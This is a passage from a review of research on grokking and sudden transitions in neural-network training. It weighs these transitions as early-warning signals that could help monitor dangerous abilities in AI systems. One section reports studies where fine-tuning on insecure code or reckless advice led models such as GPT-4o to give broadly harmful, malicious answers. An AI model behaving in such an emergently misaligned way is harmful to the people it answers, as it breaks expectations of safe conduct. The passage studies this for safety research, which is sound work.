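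In slow runs, the lead was as much as 90–97% of the time to grokking. A warning that early is little help in predicting when grokking will occur. Xu fitted a curve relating the lead to the time of grokking, but it gives an impossible result for the slowest command run. That run grokked at about step 115,000, and the curve gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began.

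False alarms are also a problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), an earlier paper on the same signal, reports that the signal grew to 30–50 times its baseline even in control runs that never grokked. Xu's alarm rule requires both tenfold growth and a minimum absolute value. The controls met the first condition, so only the minimum could have prevented false alarms.

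Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured how well a network's internal representations separate examples with different answers. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, a detector based on this measure raised an alarm before grokking every time, by an average of 950 steps out of about 5,100. With more training data, the lead disappeared. Golwala's explanation, that representations and test accuracy improve together when data are plentiful, is plausible. But the networks with the most data grokked at about step 3,000, exactly when the detector took its baseline, so it could not have given advance warning. The experiments had no control runs in which grokking was impossible, so they give no false-alarm rate. The measure also needs held-out examples with known answers, so a test for the ability must already exist.

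The lead times in these three papers may look longer than they would be in practice. Each paper dates grokking to the point where test accuracy reaches 95%, 98% or 99%, near the end of its rise, so test accuracy may already have been rising during part of the lead time.

Golwala also tested interventions when the alarm went off. Cutting weight decay delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average, and cutting the learning rate prevented it within the 20,000 steps allowed in two of three runs. Raising either one made grokking happen earlier. This supports a concern Samin raised in 2023, that a tool for detecting new abilities could also help people produce them faster. It is unclear how much the timing of the alarm mattered, because Golwala did not test the same changes at arbitrary times. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a full safety system would have to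 monitor a quantity, set limits in advance, intervene when the quantity crosses them and check that the ability does not return. The review found no published system that does all of this at scale.

An investigator who responds to an early-warning signal also needs to know whether the network has finished changing. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) audited effective rank, a common measure of complexity that is roughly the number of independent directions a set of weights uses. In small networks that had learned modular arithmetic, effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value, and it took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. Two sets of runs had almost the same effective rank at grokking, 46 and 48, but ended at about 42 and 12. The audit covers only measurements taken at or after grokking, so it does not test the early-warning signals themselves.

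Murfet guessed in 2023 that the information needed to understand a new structure would be present at the transition. That may still be right, since a complete circuit can exist alongside remnants of memorization. But Truong's results suggest that a snapshot taken at the jump can be a poor guide to the finished network.

### Doubts about the programme

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which their programme could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with most structure forming gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody could pick out the important ones. Each might involve so much of the network that researchers would have to reinterpret all of it every time. Or the structures might be too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the finished model.

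The evidence so far does not show how often transitions occur. If Nanda's conjecture is right, a large model goes through an enormous number of small transitions, and an alarm for each would be useless without some way to rank them. Five stages are easy to handle, but they come from a very small model, and the researchers who found them expected changes in larger models to be more gradual. More encouragingly, a transition in a simple skill can involve few components. Just 16 accounted for most of a jump in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually and their combined effect was a sharp jump. A search for the part that suddenly changed would find nothing there.

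The term "phase transition" causes confusion. When the founders announced Timaeus, a commenter asked people who use the term to say whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise. An S-shaped curve is easy to find and is not, on its own, evidence that Watanabe's theory applies.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later called the programme one of the most interesting in the field but questioned its focus. She thought it should focus mainly on singular learning theory's potential to explain why neural networks generalize, whether or not phase transitions are involved. Safety training is of little use unless a model also behaves well in situations the training did not cover, so developers need to know what conditions would guarantee that.

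Grokking gives her argument some support. The memorized table and the general rule fit the training data equally well, and which one the network ends up with matters more than when it switches. A monitor for sudden changes might never detect a model that drifted gradually towards a harmful rule. Timaeus described its 2025 agenda in similarly broad terms, as an attempt to understand how training data give rise to a model's behaviour.

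But Kosoy's alternative needs a more complete theory than anyone has. She noted that the theory doesn't yet explain how ideal Bayesian learning relates to gradient descent, or what distinguishes neural networks from other models it covers. An alarm could be useful without either explanation if its error rates are known and low enough for people to act on it.

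## From toy arithmetic to large models: doubts and tests, 2022–2026

Researchers developed most of these warning signals on small networks that grokked. The signals will help with large models only if those models learn in a similar way, and by the end of 2022 there was already evidence that grokking depends on unusual training conditions.

### Switching grokking on and off

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained grokking by the overall size of a network's weights. In their account, solutions that generalize have weights of roughly one size. Larger weights can also fit the training examples, but mostly in ways that fail on other examples. A network that starts with very large weights soon reaches one of these memorizing solutions. Its training loss is then close to zero and barely changes the weights, so the network generalizes only after weight decay has slowly shrunk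 them to the right size.

This account predicts the length of the delay. If weight decay alone shrinks the weights, the delay is about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, where w₀ is the weights' initial size, w_c is the size at which the network generalizes and γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving γ should double the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training examples stayed the same.

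They then produced grokking on ordinary tasks by using oversized initial weights and very little data. When they cut the training set for handwritten digits from 60,000 images to 1,000, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training images. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted its training examples within 100 steps but began to generalize only around step 1,000, and it improved less sharply than networks did in arithmetic. A network predicting a property of molecules improved suddenly around step 10,000 when its initial weights were three times the usual size. None of the three tasks showed grokking with normal initial weights. The researchers also nearly eliminated grokking in an addition task by holding the weights at a small fixed size.

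One proposed explanation for why arithmetic gives the most dramatic results is that accuracy there depends more on the network's internal representation. A network with a poor representation of handwritten digits can still get about 95% of them right, so improving the representation adds little. In modular arithmetic, a network with a poor representation does no better than chance. Nobody knows whether a dangerous ability would be more like recognizing digits or doing modular arithmetic.

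### The case against relevance

Some alignment researchers concluded from results like these that grokking is mostly a recovery from a poor training setup, which makes the network memorize until weight decay eventually corrects the mistake. Engineers who train large models try hard to avoid such setups, and with a good one the network generalizes from the start. If this is right, grokking is a puzzle about small networks but a weak guide to advanced AI. These researchers also disliked the name, because "grok" suggests a flash of understanding. "Delayed generalization" describes the same curves without implying that the change is fast or deep. Even some of those who had worked hardest to explain grokking thought others made too much of it.

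Their best argument is that language models repeat their training data much less than Power's division network did. That network went through its examples about 100,000 times before it learned the rule. A language model usually sees most of its text once or a few times during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. It therefore has much less opportunity to memorize everything and then spend most of its training with nothing left to learn from the training loss.

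This is a good reason to doubt that large models go through the long delay seen in grokking, but a weaker reason to think that their abilities form gradually. Abilities can improve sharply without a delay, as Nanda's runs with more data and the induction heads in language models both showed.

A training setup that is good on average can still provide little data for a particular skill, if only a few hundred documents in a huge collection are relevant to it. Repeated training on the same data may also become more common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking matters for language models because high-quality human text is running out, and that longer training on the same data might produce new generalization. Its evidence for such generalization comes from small arithmetic tasks, and it lists other ways around the shortage, such as synthetic data.

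### Two competing circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) offered a more detailed explanation. It proposed that two kinds of circuit compete in a network that groks. A memorizing circuit forms quickly. A general circuit, which computes the rule, forms slowly but is more efficient: it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually strengthens the general circuit at the expense of the memorizing one. In a simplified simulation, grokking disappeared when the researchers made the general circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, or let both form at the same speed.

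The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. The memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while the general rule already covers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule always needs 30 units of weight and memorizing needs 2 units per hundred examples. Memorizing then needs less weight until there are 1,500 examples, after which the rule needs less. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size and used it to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

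The researchers called the first predicted effect "ungrokking". If a network that has learned the rule continues training on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than using the rule. The network should then lose the rule, even though it already answers every example in the subset correctly. Experiments on addition modulo 113 confirmed this. Test accuracy stayed high after further training on large subsets but fell almost to zero after further training on small ones. The transition was sharp, and changing the strength of weight decay did not shift the subset size at which it occurred.

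The second was "semi-grokking". Near the critical size the circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture of them and reach only middling test accuracy. Out of 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or rose in several separate steps, before generalizing fully.

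Correctly predicting new behaviour is better evidence for an explanation than fitting known results. Ungrokking also suggests a risk that further training on a narrow dataset could make a model lose something general it had learned, while its score on that dataset remained perfect.

The theory is incomplete because it relies on weight decay, and Power's million-step run grokked without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits. They had not tested how the results change with network size. One of them later predicted that more parameters would change quantities such as the critical dataset size, but mostly not the kinds of behaviour.

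That prediction is about larger networks in general, but language models also differ from toy networks in the range of skills they learn. Modular addition gives a sharp jump because nothing useful lies between memorizing the table and knowing the rule. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect the circuits for these to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. If many partly general circuits replace one another, the overall score could rise smoothly. The theory that best explains grokking therefore gives a reason not to expect one large jump in a language model.

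### Delays in language-model pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They tested ten evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints, released by the model's developers, on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a passage of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low.

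They found "local" grokking, in which different groups of text reached a low loss at different times and accuracy on related test questions rose later. They found no single moment when the model had memorized most of its text and then began to generalize on most of the tests. The lag between memorization and improved accuracy was longer for text that the model memorized later. In mathematics and programming, the model also had to memorize many more passages before its scores improved steadily.

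The evidence for a lag is better than the evidence for jumps. Li and colleagues concentrated on questions that the model eventually answered consistently, and grouped them by the checkpoint at which this began. Questions grouped this way will show a jump at that checkpoint even if the model's ability is growing smoothly. With only ten checkpoints, a rise between two of them could have taken about a tenth of the training. Because the model saw most text only once, a low loss on a passage may reflect general patterns learned from other text, which is already a kind of generalization.

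Li and colleagues also proposed a way to monitor generalization without a test. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, the routes for different passages became more similar, and each route became smoother from layer to layer. Both measures, similarity and smoothness, correlated strongly with test accuracy in all four subjects (an absolute correlation of 0.92 or more). But the researchers calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise, when any quantity with a steady trend would correlate well, so the results do not show that the measures could predict the rise.

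A narrower test gives clearer evidence of delay. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They separated familiar cases from new ones by the model's exposure during pretraining to the shortest phrase containing each contrast. Generalization came late for all five grammatical phenomena they studied, and afterwards the model's internal representations better predicted whether a sentence was grammatical. This supports the idea that something like grokking's delay can occur for single skills during pretraining, although a delay can end gradually.

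### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning has produced an example closer to what safety researchers feared, because the change was harmful and unintended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

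To see when misalignment develops, the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to give misaligned answers a higher probability than models trained on secure code did, and that probability then rose steadily. The code written by the two groups had begun to differ earlier, which reminded the researchers of grokking. These results are some evidence that misalignment develops after a delay, but little evidence that it appears suddenly.

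Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. The sharpest example was DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters. At step 8 of a 40-step run, it had learned 93% of the insecure-code task and was not measurably more misaligned than a version trained on secure code, but soon afterwards it became much more misaligned.

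When Schreiber and Goldstein say emergent misalignment arrives late, they mainly mean later than the model learns the task. In DeepSeek-V3.1 it began about a fifth of the way through the run. They counted a checkpoint as safe unless its difference from the secure version was statistically significant, so they could have missed a small, gradual increase that started earlier.

The two teams also disagree about whether developers can prevent misalignment by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues thought misalignment was too closely connected to the task for this to work. In five of Schreiber and Goldstein's seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But when they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented it without losing more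 than 10% of what the model had learned about the task. Whether stopping early works seems to depend on how closely the training data resemble the harm.

None of this is grokking in the strict sense. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models on each example only once, and the models learned to write insecure code for new problems before the wider misalignment appeared. The delay between the two may be the more useful finding for safety, because a developer who watched only the score on the intended task would have missed the misalignment.

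Apparent jumps in such experiments also need careful checking. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The risky advice produced misalignment, and they looked for a matching sudden change inside the model. They found a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in the model's answers or recur in later phases.

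At first the model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which made the recovery look faster and more lasting than it was. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

### Larger tables and wider networks

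Researchers can also connect small networks to large ones by measuring what changes as size increases. Physicists use a similar method to identify phase transitions in the strict sense. A change that would be perfectly sharp in an infinitely large system is smoothed out in a small one and sharpens as the system grows, while an ordinary gradual change stays gradual. To apply this method to grokking, researchers first have to decide what "size" means.

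In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the modular addition table by increasing the modulus, but kept the network the same. At the end of training, they measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few directions. High concentration indicates that the network has found a structured solution. Concentration was low when networks trained on a small fraction of the table and high when they trained on a large one. As the modulus grew, the change from low to high became sharper and stayed near a training fraction of about 40%. The variation between runs also kept growing with the modulus, as expected in a phase transition, although the researchers could not determine what type of transition it was.

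This is good evidence of a sharp boundary in the amount of data. Bi and colleagues compared networks only after training, so their result doesn't show that learning becomes more sudden over training time. It is also weak evidence about larger models, because the researchers never increased the network's size.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) varied network size from 81 to 2,001 parameters. The main task was XOR, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR has only four possible examples, and Wang used all four for both training and testing, so the sudden learning here was not delayed generalization. Wang simulated how far a large update to one weight would spread to others, and compared the largest cascades across network sizes. Before accuracy jumped, the largest cascade grew with network size more slowly than the number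 of parameters (exponent 0.90), and afterwards it grew faster (1.20). Wang did not test whether the jump itself became sharper in larger networks.

Grokking also seems to become less dependable on larger tables. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compared networks of different sizes over ten runs each. As the modulus grew, fewer sizes showed a delay in all ten runs, and at moduli of 193, 197 and 199 no size did.

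Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how much network size affects the timing. The study covered 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, using simple networks with 100,000 to 960,000 parameters. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted this formula to them:

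T ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

T is the number of steps before the network generalizes, H is its width, D is the fraction of the table used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalization about four times faster, since 2^2.04 is 4.1. Doubling the width makes it only about 1.2 times faster. Kataria estimates that each step then takes four times as much computation, so the wider network needs over three times as much in total.

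The formula is relevant to the conjecture that a late rise in accuracy could look like a sudden gain with scale if larger networks reached it in fewer steps. Kataria's wider networks did reach it sooner, but the effect is weak. By the formula, halving the number of steps through width alone would require a network about 13 times as wide. That is far beyond the range Kataria studied, which covered only three widths, the largest four times the smallest. The formula also leaves 27% of the variation in timing unexplained. Kataria did not test transformers or ordinary text, so the figures may be quite different for language models.
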